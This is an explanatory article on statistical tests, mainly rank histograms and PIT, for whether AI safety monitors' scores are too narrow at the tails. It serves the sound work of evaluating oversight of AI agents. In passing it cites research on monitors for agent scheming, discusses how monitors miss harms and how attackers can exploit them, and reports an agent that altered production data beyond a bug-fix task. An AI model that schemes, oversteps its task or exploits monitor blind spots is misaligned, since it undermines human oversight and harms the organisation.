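# Testing whether AI monitors' score distributions are too narrow at the tails

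## Monitors, their scores, and what "too narrow" means

An AI monitor is an automated system that scores how harmful or suspicious another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions are. Some monitors screen single prompts and responses while a user waits. Others read a whole transcript, the record of everything an AI agent wrote, ran and got back during a task, often after the agent has finished. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use monitors of this sort on agents that do internal work such as safety research and model training, with human reviewers judging whatever the monitors flag.

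Reviewers mostly see the highest scores, so it matters a great deal how scores behave in the tail, the extreme end of their range. A distribution is too narrow, or overconfident, when extreme outcomes occur more often than the probability it assigns them. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for detecting this fault, because weather services have issued probability forecasts for decades. Safety researchers can use the same methods, though monitor outputs violate some of the assumptions behind them.

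### A monitor that scores transcripts from 1 to 10

A hypothetical company's coding agents produce 100,000 transcripts a week. A monitor reads each one and rates its severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm to the organisation). Reviewers grade a sample on the same scale, and their grade serves as the reference severity.

The company is imaginary, but Apollo Research, which builds monitors, used the same scale in two 2026 papers. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, 16 language models scored 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10, after the researchers had planted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions. *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* used the scale on 1,094 sessions.

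Every test of a monitor compares its scores with reference severities, and any errors in those references carry over into the results. Apollo Research took its references from a slower pipeline of several models that had access to the details of each planted failure, and the team adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own reading in 99 of 100 cases. A model can do well against such a reference partly by sharing the pipeline's tendencies, which Apollo Research names as the most important caveat. Human reviewers also make errors.

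To act on the scores, the company needs a threshold. Suppose the monitor flags every transcript it scores 7 or higher, and a transcript counts as harmful if its reference severity is 7 or higher and benign otherwise. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful transcripts that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are harmful.

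Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate is 15%. The monitor flags 85 of the week's 100 harmful transcripts and 4,995 benign ones, so reviewers open about 60 transcripts for every harmful one they find. Researchers commonly use a 5% false-alarm rate; METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, set its threshold to give exactly that rate on innocent runs. That rate may be far too high in deployment. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, built monitors for scheming, an agent's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. They expect scheming to be rare, and they argue that the false-alarm rate therefore determines whether a monitor is usable.

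To get about 100 false alarms a week instead of 5,000, the company has to find the score that only one benign transcript in 1,000 reaches. A labelled sample of 2,000 benign transcripts would contain about two that score that high.

### Where scores come from

The simplest monitor is a general language model with instructions. Storf and colleagues had theirs write out its reasoning and then give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They recorded a 5 when they could not extract a valid score. METR had its monitor give the probability, from 0 to 1, that the transcript deserves a flag. Such scores are coarser than their scales suggest. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found that when models graded candidate training data from 0 to 100, the spread of their grades was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. The scale also affects how well grades match human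 ones. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the best agreement on 0–5 and the weakest on 0–10.

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An operator with access to those probabilities can see how probable each possible score was, which gives more information than the written score alone. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this for models that grade text. It normalises the probabilities of the score tokens so that they sum to one, then averages the scores using those probabilities as weights.

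A single whole-number score leaves out how likely the monitor considers other scores. For example, a monitor might put 90% on a score of 4 and 5% each on 3 and 5 for one transcript. For another, it might put 50% on 4, 20% on 3, 10% on 5, 15% on 8 and 5% on 9. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.0 and 4.75. The more important difference for a company with a threshold at 7 is that the second transcript has a 20% chance of crossing it, while the first has none.

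Guard models, which developers train specially for moderation, usually apply the same idea to two tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", and use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the overconfidence in existing guards to this method. If a guard reasons in text before giving its verdict, the reasoning may remove almost all the remaining uncertainty. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one.

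An operator who can't get token probabilities can run one monitor several times, or several monitors once each, and treat the resulting set of scores, called an ensemble, as a sample. Repeated runs of one monitor measure how much its scores vary, not how far they are from the reference. Apollo Research found that averaging repeated runs of one model cancels its noise but not its bias, while the biases of different models partly offset one another.

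Even when several models score the same session, all of their scores can fall on one side of the reference. In one of Apollo's sessions, an agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but instead ran a full production pipeline and changed production data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8, and seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave scores of 2, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7, all below the reference. In another session, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference was 2, and eight models gave scores from 1 to 8, a range that includes the reference. Apollo picked these two sessions to illustrate how models disagree, and it would take a count over many sessions to determine whether an ensemble is too narrow.

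An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a text without a written verdict, using the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The simplest version described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages these sums over the text, and applies a logistic function to get a score between 0 and 1. The paper's newer designs use the highest value in the text instead of the average, so that a short harmful passage is not averaged away in a long document. The Google DeepMind team also tried a cascade that sends only the cases with middling scores, about 8%, to a language model and accepts the probe's classification without a second check when the score is very low or very high.

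### Three distributions

"Too narrow" can apply to three different things in a monitoring system, and each needs its own tests.

The *predictive distribution* is the spread of values a monitor gives for the reference severity of one transcript. It may come from score-token probabilities, repeated runs or several monitors. It is too narrow if reference severities fall outside it, or far out in its tails, more often than it implies. Rank histograms suit ensembles and count how often the reference falls at each position among the ordered scores. Coverage tests suit monitors that state an interval, such as "between 3 and 6 with 90% probability", and count how often the reference falls outside it. Neither test applies to a monitor that gives only a single score, such as 7, because it has no predictive distribution.

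The *harm probability* is a single number between 0 and 1, which implies a distribution over two outcomes, harmful and benign. That distribution narrows as the number approaches 0 or 1. If a monitor assigns 0.001 to each of 10,000 transcripts, about 10 of them should turn out to be harmful. If reviewers find 100, the monitor has given harm a tenth of the probability it should have. The test for this compares the monitor's probabilities with observed frequencies, particularly close to 0 and 1.

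The *class score distribution* is the spread of scores over all benign transcripts, or over all harmful ones. In the notation of *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), it is the distribution of the score S given the class Y. Strictly speaking, only the operator's estimate of this distribution can be too narrow. Suppose 2 of the company's 2,000 labelled benign transcripts scored 9 or more, so the company sets the threshold at 9 and expects 100 false alarms a week. If 1% of benign transcripts in new traffic reach 9, it gets 1,000. Checking the threshold on fresh benign data exposes this error. For harmful transcripts, the dangerous tail is the low one, where a serious incident scores 1 or 2 and no threshold with a manageable number of false alarms would catch it. The company can check this tail by analysing misses on held-out data, meaning labelled items that weren't used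 to build the monitor or set its threshold. Tail models extend either estimate past the most extreme score observed, but they require further assumptions.

### Calibration, sharpness and exchangeability

The standard vocabulary comes from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Calibration is statistical consistency between forecasts and what happens, so nobody can assess it from the forecasts alone. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and depends on nothing else. For a harm probability s and an outcome Y that equals 1 for a harmful item, calibration has a compact form:

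P(Y = 1 | s) = s

Of all the transcripts to which the monitor gives 0.2, one in five should prove harmful.

A monitor can be calibrated without being useful. With a base rate of one in 1,000, a monitor that gives every transcript a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help reviewers decide where to look. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about medical risk scores. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster, who used all the available information, with one who issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both forecasters' 90% intervals captured about 90% of outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the other's were 4.65. Their rule is therefore that sharper (narrower) distributions are better, provided they are calibrated. Distributions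 that are too narrow fail that condition. Widening all of them until no test detects a problem would make the monitor trustworthy but not very useful.

"Calibration" also has a looser sense. Apollo Research uses the average gap between a model's score and the reference severity as a proxy for "absolute calibration". A model can have a small average gap and still be badly wrong in the few cases that matter most, so this measure does not test for narrow tails.

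Calibration also depends on the base rate. Storf and colleagues tested on sets in which half of the transcripts were harmful, which is sensible for comparing monitors. If a monitor is calibrated on such a set, a score of 0.9 means that the odds of harm are 9 to 1. Suppose that only one in 1,000 transcripts is harmful in deployment, but that harmful and benign transcripts each resemble those in the test set. The false-alarm and miss rates then stay the same, but Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm by 1/999. The probability of harm is therefore about 0.9%, and the score of 0.9 is about 100 times too high.

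Flores and colleagues note that if the company makes only one decision, at one threshold, the monitor's probabilities need only put transcripts on the correct side of that threshold. Errors elsewhere on the scale don't affect that decision. This is a reason to test calibration near the threshold, which for monitors is usually in the tail.

Most of the tests also rely on exchangeability. A set of values is exchangeable if reordering the values doesn't change their joint distribution. If seven scores and a reference severity are exchangeable and no two are equal, the reference is equally likely to hold any of the eight ranks, so it exceeds all seven scores in one transcript out of eight on average. Under that assumption, the production-pipeline session would not be unusual. But a reviewer's grade may not be exchangeable with the outputs of language models.

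*CORA* (2026) presents a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones. Given 999 labelled actions and a harm limit of 1%, the method picks the most permissive threshold that would have let through at most 9 harmful actions. If new actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, the expected rate of harmful actions on new data is then at most 1%, however poorly calibrated the raw scores are. A new type of task can break exchangeability, and so can an attacker who has studied the monitor.

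### What narrowness does at the tails

Normal distributions can illustrate the effect of a forecast that is too narrow, although real severities are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose a transcript's true severity is normally distributed around the forecast's centre with a standard deviation of 1, but the forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecast's central 90% interval extends 1.645 of its standard deviations, or 0.82 units, either side of the centre. The true severity falls outside that interval 41% of the time, instead of 10%.

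That is a factor of four, and the factor grows quickly further out. The forecast's one-in-a-thousand upper point is 3.09 of its own standard deviations above the centre, or 1.55 units, but the true value exceeds that point about 6% of the time.

| Upper point of the forecast | Chance of exceeding it, by the forecast | Actual chance | Too often by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 26% | 2.6 |
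| 1 in 100 | 1% | 12% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.1% | 61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 3.1% | 315 |

If the forecast is centred at 5 on the company's scale, its one-in-a-thousand point is about 6.5, roughly where a severity rounds up to 7 and calls for a flag. The forecast implies that one transcript in 1,000 of this type is that serious, but one in 16 actually is.

A forecast with half the correct width is badly wrong. One with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 looks much better, but the truth falls outside its 90% interval 19% of the time instead of 10%, and passes its one-in-a-thousand point nearly seven times too often. Such an error barely affects an average over all transcripts, because most transcripts fall in the middle of the distribution, where a slightly narrow forecast does fairly well.

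Data are scarce in the tails. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions in Apollo Research's set had a reference severity of 10, because catastrophes are hard to plant convincingly, and the researchers warn that conclusions about the top of the scale rest on few examples. With 2,904 transcripts and the half-width forecast above, about 178 outcomes would pass the one-in-a-thousand point instead of the expected 3, so the error would be obvious without a formal test. If a forecast is only 10% too narrow, outcomes pass its one-in-ten-thousand point four times too often, but in 2,904 transcripts that means about one outcome instead of 0.3. A forecast of the correct width would produce one or more about a quarter of the time.

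### Why a good AUROC is no reassurance

Papers on monitors usually report the AUROC first. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three harmful transcripts score 9, 7 and 4 and four benign ones score 5, 3, 2 and 2, the harmful transcript scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92.

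The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we square every score in the example, the same eleven pairs come out the same way. In general, if g is strictly increasing, then g(a) is greater than g(b) exactly when a is greater than b, so no pair changes and neither does the AUROC. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this and contrasts the AUROC with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which depends on the numbers themselves. The function has to be strictly increasing because, as *proxymate* (2026) points out, a function such as rounding can turn different scores into ties, and then the AUROC may change.

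Squaring the odds of a calibrated monitor's harm probabilities makes the monitor severely overconfident but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the transcripts keep the same ranking. A probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, becomes odds of 1 to 9,801, or about 0.01%. At the other end, 99% becomes about 99.99%. Of the transcripts that now have a probability of 0.01%, one in 100 is still harmful, about 98 times as many as the new probability implies.

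The AUROC can't assess predictive distributions because it uses one score per transcript and ignores the spread around that score. For class score distributions, it compares harmful and benign transcripts within a single sample, so it can't show whether a threshold chosen on that sample will still work next month. It also averages over every threshold, including many that would flag more transcripts than reviewers could check, so even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 can miss a tenth or more of the harmful transcripts at a 5% false-alarm rate, judging by the figures in METR (2025).

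In real guard models, too, better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. Lek and colleagues compared their guard with existing ones on a set of safety benchmarks. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe items best by a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, scoring 94.1 out of 100 against 92.7 for theirs. But its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for their guard, and it made substantially more errors at a confidence above 90%. Recalibration could in principle narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy without changing the ranking, but, as *proxymate* notes, no strictly increasing adjustment of the scores will fix a monitor that ranks badly.

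## Rank histograms: how they are built and read

A rank histogram tests whether repeated scores for the same transcript spread widely enough to cover the reference severity as often as they should. Heinrich's *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020) credits the idea to three groups of meteorologists who worked independently in the 1990s. Anderson's *A method for producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations* (1996) used the members of a forecast ensemble to divide the number line into intervals that should each be equally likely to contain the true value. It found that a climate model's forecasts varied too little in the upper atmosphere. Hamill and Colucci's *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts* (1997) studied an ensemble with ten members from one weather model and five from another. A company could pool runs of two monitors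 in the same way. The third group, Talagrand, Vautard and Strauss, wrote *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems* (1997), and many forecasters still call the plot a Talagrand diagram.

To build a rank histogram, the company runs its monitor n times on a transcript, sorts the n scores and finds where the reference severity falls among them. The rank is 1 if the reference lies below every score and n + 1 if it lies above every score. The company repeats this for all its labelled transcripts and plots how many references have each rank.

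Suppose the monitor reports probability-weighted averages, and nine runs give 3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.8 and 5.3. The reference is the average of three reviewers' grades, 4.7. Seven scores are lower, so the reference has rank 8 out of 10. In Apollo Research's production-pipeline session, the reference severity of 8 has the top rank, 8 out of 8. A reference of 10 would have had the same rank, because rank doesn't measure how far the reference is from the scores.

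### Why every rank is equally likely

Call the reference severity Y and the scores X₁, …, Xₙ, and suppose for now that no two of them are equal. Exactly one of these n + 1 values has rank k, so

P(Y has rank k) + P(X₁ has rank k) + … + P(Xₙ has rank k) = 1

If the values are exchangeable, swapping Y with any of the scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The n + 1 probabilities are therefore equal, so each is 1/(n + 1).

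The proof doesn't require a normal distribution or any other particular shape, and the scores for a transcript don't have to be independent of one another. *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting* (Bröcker and Kantz, 2011) uses exchangeability as the basis for judging ensembles, partly because it is the property a flat histogram needs.

Talts and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, prove the same result by a different route, for independent draws from the correct distribution. Let p be the probability that a single run scores below the reference. Given p, the number of runs that score below it is binomial. If the runs come from the correct distribution, p is uniform between 0 and 1, and averaging over p gives

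∫₀¹ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = 1/(n + 1)

for every k from 0 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This version is useful because it also covers ensembles that are wrong. If the scores are too tightly bunched, the reference often lies far from most of them, so p is close to 0 or 1 too often and the outer ranks fill up.

### Reading the shape

A calibrated ensemble gives a roughly flat histogram, one that is too narrow gives a U shape, and one that is too wide gives a dome. A slope suggests bias. For example, if the monitor scores transcripts too low, references cluster in the high ranks.

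Thorarinsdottir's lecture slides *Forecast evaluation I* (2021) show these shapes using normal forecasts with the wrong width or centre. The table below shows the results of a similar calculation for 500 transcripts with nine independent runs each, where true severities have a standard deviation of 1 around the correct centre.

| Ensemble | Lowest rank | Each middle rank, on average | Highest rank |
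|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Half the correct width | 119 | 33 | 119 |
| Twice the correct width | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| Correct width, centred 0.5 too low | 21 | 47 | 100 |

Distinguishing bias from narrowness requires reading the lowest and highest ranks together. An ensemble centred 0.5 too low puts 100 references in the highest rank, and so does an unbiased ensemble with 60% of the correct width, but only the narrow ensemble also puts 100 in the lowest rank. The highest rank is more worrying for a company with a flagging threshold, because it contains the transcripts that every run underrated.

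Climate scientists still use rank histograms to find narrow ensembles. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) found that ensembles of AI climate models were too narrow, while an ensemble of conventional physics-based models tended to be too wide. The AI models' histograms differed from flat by a statistically significant amount for all three variables tested in annual data, but only for surface air temperature in monthly data.

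A histogram's shape can suggest a fault but can't prove one. Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) showed that a bias that changes with conditions can also produce a U shape, and that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram.

### Full distributions and tied scores

Some monitors provide a whole distribution for each transcript, for instance through the probabilities of their score tokens. Let F(y) be the probability of a severity of y or less under this distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) is F(Y), where Y is the reference severity that reviewers assigned. A PIT of 0.97 means that the monitor put 97% of its probability at or below Y. Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform back at least to Pearson in 1933.

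If F is continuous and strictly increasing, and Y really does follow F, then for any u between 0 and 1

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

so the PIT values are uniform. Their histogram reads just like a rank histogram, with values near 0 in place of low ranks and values near 1 in place of high ones. In fact a rank is a PIT estimated from a sample. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, point out that an estimate of F(Y) from S draws can take only the values 0, 1/S, 2/S and so on up to 1. Without ties, these are the S + 1 ranks on a different scale.

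A company with dozens of task types may not want to inspect a histogram for each. Thorarinsdottir suggests summarising each histogram by the mean and standard deviation of its PIT values. A calibrated forecast's PIT values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, and a larger standard deviation indicates that the forecast is too narrow. For the normal forecast with half the correct width, the standard deviation is 0.38.

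Whole-number severities complicate this, because F then rises in jumps and F(Y) can't be uniform. Consider the monitor from the previous section that put 20% on a severity of 3, 50% on 4, 10% on 5, 15% on 8 and 5% on 9. Its PIT can only be 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.95 or 1. The usual remedy, which Heinrich attributes to Smith in 1985, is to pick a random point within the jump:

Z = F(Y−) + V [F(Y) − F(Y−)]

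Here F(Y−) is the probability of a severity strictly below Y, and V is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Z falls between 0.80 and 0.95 if the reference is 8, and between 0.20 and 0.70 if it is 4. Each severity gets an interval as long as its probability, so Z is uniform overall if the monitor's probabilities are right. If the reference is 10, Z is 1, because the monitor gave that severity no probability.

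Tied scores in an ensemble need the same treatment. Suppose nine runs give 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the reference is 5. Five scores are lower and three are equal, so the reference could have rank 6, 7, 8 or 9, and the company picks one at random. *IRENE* (2026), which describes a rainfall forecasting model for Italy, breaks ties this way. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) confirms that the ranks stay uniform under exchangeability. Always giving the reference the lowest possible rank would tilt the histogram, and a reader would mistake the tilt for bias.

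Randomisation adds noise, so two analysts with the same data can get slightly different histograms. They can avoid this by splitting each transcript's count between bins. With ten equal bins, the reference of 8 above would add two-thirds of a count to the ninth bin (0.8 to 0.9) and one-third to the tenth. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that removing the noise this way makes tests more powerful. But split counts vary less than whole ones, so the standard critical values for the chi-squared test no longer apply.

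### A worked example

Suppose the company labels 500 transcripts and runs its monitor nine times on each. There are ten possible ranks, so if the ensemble were calibrated, about 50 references would fall in each. The company finds 90 references in the lowest rank, 110 in the highest and 300 in the other eight, an average of 37.5 per rank.

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed counts O and expected counts E, each divided by E:

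χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E = (90 − 50)²/50 + (110 − 50)²/50 + 8 × (37.5 − 50)²/50 = 32 + 72 + 25 = 129

This calculation assumes the eight middle counts are equal, and any unevenness among them would raise the total. Because the ten counts must add up to 500, the statistic has 9 degrees of freedom. A calibrated ensemble would produce a value above 16.9 only 5% of the time, so 129 is far too large to attribute to chance.

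Two-fifths of the references fall outside the range of all nine runs, twice the expected share, which is strong evidence that the monitor's score distributions are too narrow. There is little evidence of overall bias. The counts in the two end bins differ by 20, but that difference would have a standard deviation of about 14 if a reference outside the range were equally likely to be on either side. In 22% of transcripts, rather than the expected 10%, the true severity was higher than all nine of the monitor's scores.

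Ranks ignore distance, so it helps to check the size of the errors too. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give a standard comparison. If the reference and the n scores are exchangeable, the mean squared error of the ensemble average should be (n + 1)/n times the average variance among the scores, or 10/9 for nine runs. If the variance among the runs averages 0.36, the mean squared error should be about 0.40. An unbiased ensemble with 60% of the correct width, which fits the outer counts in this example well, would have a mean squared error of 1.04. Dirkson and Buehner warn that bias also inflates the error and can be mistaken for narrowness, and that an ensemble can satisfy the equation without being reliable.

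### Choosing bins and tests

People are not very good at judging flatness by eye. Heinrich had more than 15 statisticians label 432 histograms as uniform or not. A histogram's distance from flatness can be measured by dividing its chi-squared statistic by the number of observations. The rule that best matched the statisticians' labels, agreeing with four in five, was to reject a histogram when this distance exceeded 0.1. In the worked example it is 0.26, so most people would see that the histogram isn't flat.

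The same cut-off is too strict with few transcripts and too lenient with many. For 100 transcripts and ten ranks, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a chi-squared statistic of 10, which a calibrated ensemble exceeds about a third of the time. For 500 transcripts, an ensemble with 80% of the correct width would have a statistic of about 33 on average, well above the critical value, but a distance of only 0.07, below the cut-off.

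Heinrich recommends at most about ten bins for a plot, and five or fewer when there are under 100 observations. Two bins are too few, because merging the company's ten ranks into two halves would give counts of about 240 and 260 references and hide the U shape. An analyst can use any number of bins, even one that does not divide n + 1, by converting each rank r to (r − 1 + V)/(n + 1), where V is a random number between 0 and 1, and sorting the results into equal intervals.

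This advice applies to plots, but formal tests should use the original ranks because merging them discards information. Merging into five bins lowers the statistic in the worked example from 129 to about 49, though it also lowers the critical value to 9.5. Using too many runs makes the chi-squared approximation unreliable, because the expected count in each rank becomes small. A common rule of thumb is to keep the expected count at five or more per rank, which allows up to 99 runs for 500 transcripts.

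The reliability index, another measure of flatness, adds up the absolute differences between the observed and expected shares. In the worked example, it is 0.4 if all the middle counts are below 50. Another test uses entropy. Heinrich reports that Wilks compared both with chi-squared in 2019 and recommended chi-squared, partly because it is generally better at detecting ensembles that are too narrow.

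The chi-squared statistic doesn't depend on the order of the ranks, so shuffling the company's ten counts would remove the U shape but leave the statistic at 129. A company that specifically suspects narrowness can do better by counting only the references in the two outer ranks. A calibrated ensemble would put an average of 100 of the 500 there, with a standard deviation of 8.9. The company found 200, which is 11 standard deviations above that average.

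The advantage matters most for small samples and mild faults. With only 100 transcripts, the ensemble with 80% of the correct width has an average chi-squared statistic of about 14, below the critical value. Its outer ranks hold 28 references on average instead of 20, an excess of 2.1 standard deviations, which is barely detectable. The company should choose the outer-rank test before it looks at the histogram, because testing whichever ranks look unusual would produce false discoveries.

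Meteorologists also test for particular histogram shapes. *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024) uses a test that Jolliffe and Primo developed and Zamo extended to detect waves. The test rejected flatness for raw rainfall forecasts at 94% of grid points.

The ordinary tests also assume that ranks from different transcripts are independent and that the company tests only once. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, developed tests for ranks that are correlated over time. Tesso and Vehtari offer tests for PIT values that are dependent because the same data went into each forecast. If a company checks its histogram every week, each additional check raises the overall probability of a false positive. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) addresses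 this with e-values, measures of evidence that remain valid however often the data are checked.

### How far into the tail the histogram reaches

A calibrated ensemble of nine runs puts one reference in ten in the highest rank, which covers everything above the top score. In general, the range of K scores should contain the reference in (K − 1)/(K + 1) of cases, as *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) notes, which is 80% for nine runs. The histogram can't distinguish a one-in-ten extreme from a one-in-a-thousand extreme, because both land in the same bar.

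A rank histogram can look flat even when the monitor badly underrates rare catastrophes. Suppose the monitor is perfectly calibrated on 99% of transcripts, but in the other 1% an agent causes a catastrophe of severity 10 and all nine runs score it at 4 or below. With 500 transcripts, the highest rank would contain 54.5 references on average instead of 50. That excess of 4.5 is smaller than the count's standard deviation from chance, about 7, so the histogram would usually look flat.

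More runs make the outer ranks smaller, but an outer rank that represents one event in 1,000 requires 999 runs per transcript. For 500 transcripts, that is about half a million monitor calls, and the expected count in the highest rank would be 0.5. To expect five references there, the company would have to label 5,000 transcripts and make about five million calls.

Weather services face the same difficulty. In *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*, Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007) considered daily ten-day forecasts of an event that happens four times a year. They estimated that it would take at least five years to check a stated probability of one in 50, and at least twenty years to check one in 200. Partly for this reason, they saw little to gain from ensembles larger than a few tens of members.

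A monitor that gives a full distribution doesn't need all those runs. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) sorts its PIT values into 1,000 bins, so each of the two end bins represents a one-in-a-thousand event. Labels would still be scarce, since 500 transcripts would give an average of half a reference per bin. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show that a forecast can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in the tail, and they define a separate "excess PIT" for outcomes above a high threshold.

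The company could instead extrapolate from its nine runs, but the result would depend on the tail shape it assumed. If severities and scores were both normal and the ensemble had 60% of the correct width, severities would exceed the ensemble's one-in-a-thousand point about 3% of the time, roughly 30 times too often. The same counts in the outer ranks are also compatible with a much thinner or much heavier tail.

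## Why monitor outputs often break the rank histogram's assumptions

A calibrated ensemble gives a flat histogram only if the reference severity behaves like one more run of the monitor. Real monitors often violate this. Some violations produce a U shape even though the monitor's uncertainty is correct, and others produce a flat histogram even though that uncertainty is badly wrong. A company that sees a U shape must therefore rule out several other explanations before concluding that its score distributions are too narrow.

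### Yes/no labels

Many safety datasets label a transcript only as harmful or benign. Suppose nine runs of a monitor give harm probabilities between 0.05 and 0.3 for each transcript, and the labels are coded as 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Every label then lies outside the range of the scores. If 100 of 500 labelled transcripts are harmful, the histogram has 400 labels in the lowest rank, 100 in the highest and none in between. The chi-squared statistic is 2,900, against a critical value of 16.9, and it would be just as large for a perfectly calibrated monitor.

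Monitor outputs often break the rank histogram's assumptions because each run gives the probability of harm, while the label records whether harm occurred. The randomised PIT from the previous section solves this problem. If a monitor gives harm a probability of p, it gives "benign" a probability of 1 − p, so a benign transcript gets a random value between 0 and 1 − p, and a harmful one gets a random value between 1 − p and 1. With p = 0.2, benign transcripts fall between 0 and 0.8 and harmful ones between 0.8 and 1.

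Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that a flat PIT histogram is unusually strong evidence when there are only two outcomes. Let q be the share of transcripts with stated probability p that really are harmful. The PIT values of these transcripts have density (1 − q)/(1 − p) below the point 1 − p and density q/p above it. At that point the density jumps by

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p)/[p(1 − p)]

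Each stated probability has its jump in a different place, so the jumps can't cancel. If the histogram is perfectly flat, every jump is zero, and q equals p for every probability the monitor uses.

That result assumes unlimited data and very thin bins. The monitor that gave 0.001 to each of 10,000 transcripts implied that about 10 were harmful, but 100 were. In a PIT histogram with ten bins, the top bin would hold about 1,081 transcripts instead of the expected 1,000, which is only 2.7 standard deviations too many. Counting harmful transcripts directly shows a tenfold error, so the direct comparison in the next section is much more sensitive for yes/no labels.

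With three or more ordered grades, a flat PIT histogram doesn't guarantee calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan give a counterexample, restated here in terms of severity. On half of all transcripts, a monitor assigns 50% probability to low severity and 50% to medium. On the other half, it assigns 50% to low, 25% to medium and 25% to high. The true frequencies are 75% low and 25% medium in the first half, and 25% low, 37.5% medium and 37.5% high in the second. The monitor underestimates low severity in the first half and overestimates it by the same amount in the second, so the PIT histogram is exactly flat. Yet high severity occurs 1.5 times as often as the monitor predicts.

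*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) maps how the different definitions of calibration relate. The strongest, auto-calibration, requires that whenever a monitor gives a certain distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is equivalent to having uniform PIT values for yes/no outcomes, but it is much stronger when there are more than two grades, and it is hard to check directly. Resin and colleagues suggest combining several weaker checks. A simple one compares the average stated probability of high severity with how often it occurs. This would catch the fault in the counterexample, where the monitor's average is 12.5% but 18.75% of transcripts are that severe.

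### Repeated runs of one monitor

Repeated runs can't reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose a monitor underrates agents that delete backups because its instructions don't mention backups. Every run makes the same mistake, so all nine scores may cluster closely around the wrong severity.

Let m be the average score that a transcript would get over an unlimited number of runs. Each run differs from m by random noise, and the reference differs from m by the monitor's own error. If the reference were exchangeable with the runs, these two differences would be equally large on average, but they need not be. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, can reduce the noise but may not reduce the monitor's error.

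Adding runs doesn't fix the problem, and it increases the relative error. If an ensemble has 60% of the correct width, about 20% of references fall in the highest rank with nine runs, which is twice the expected 10%. With 99 runs, about 7% fall there, which is seven times the expected 1%.

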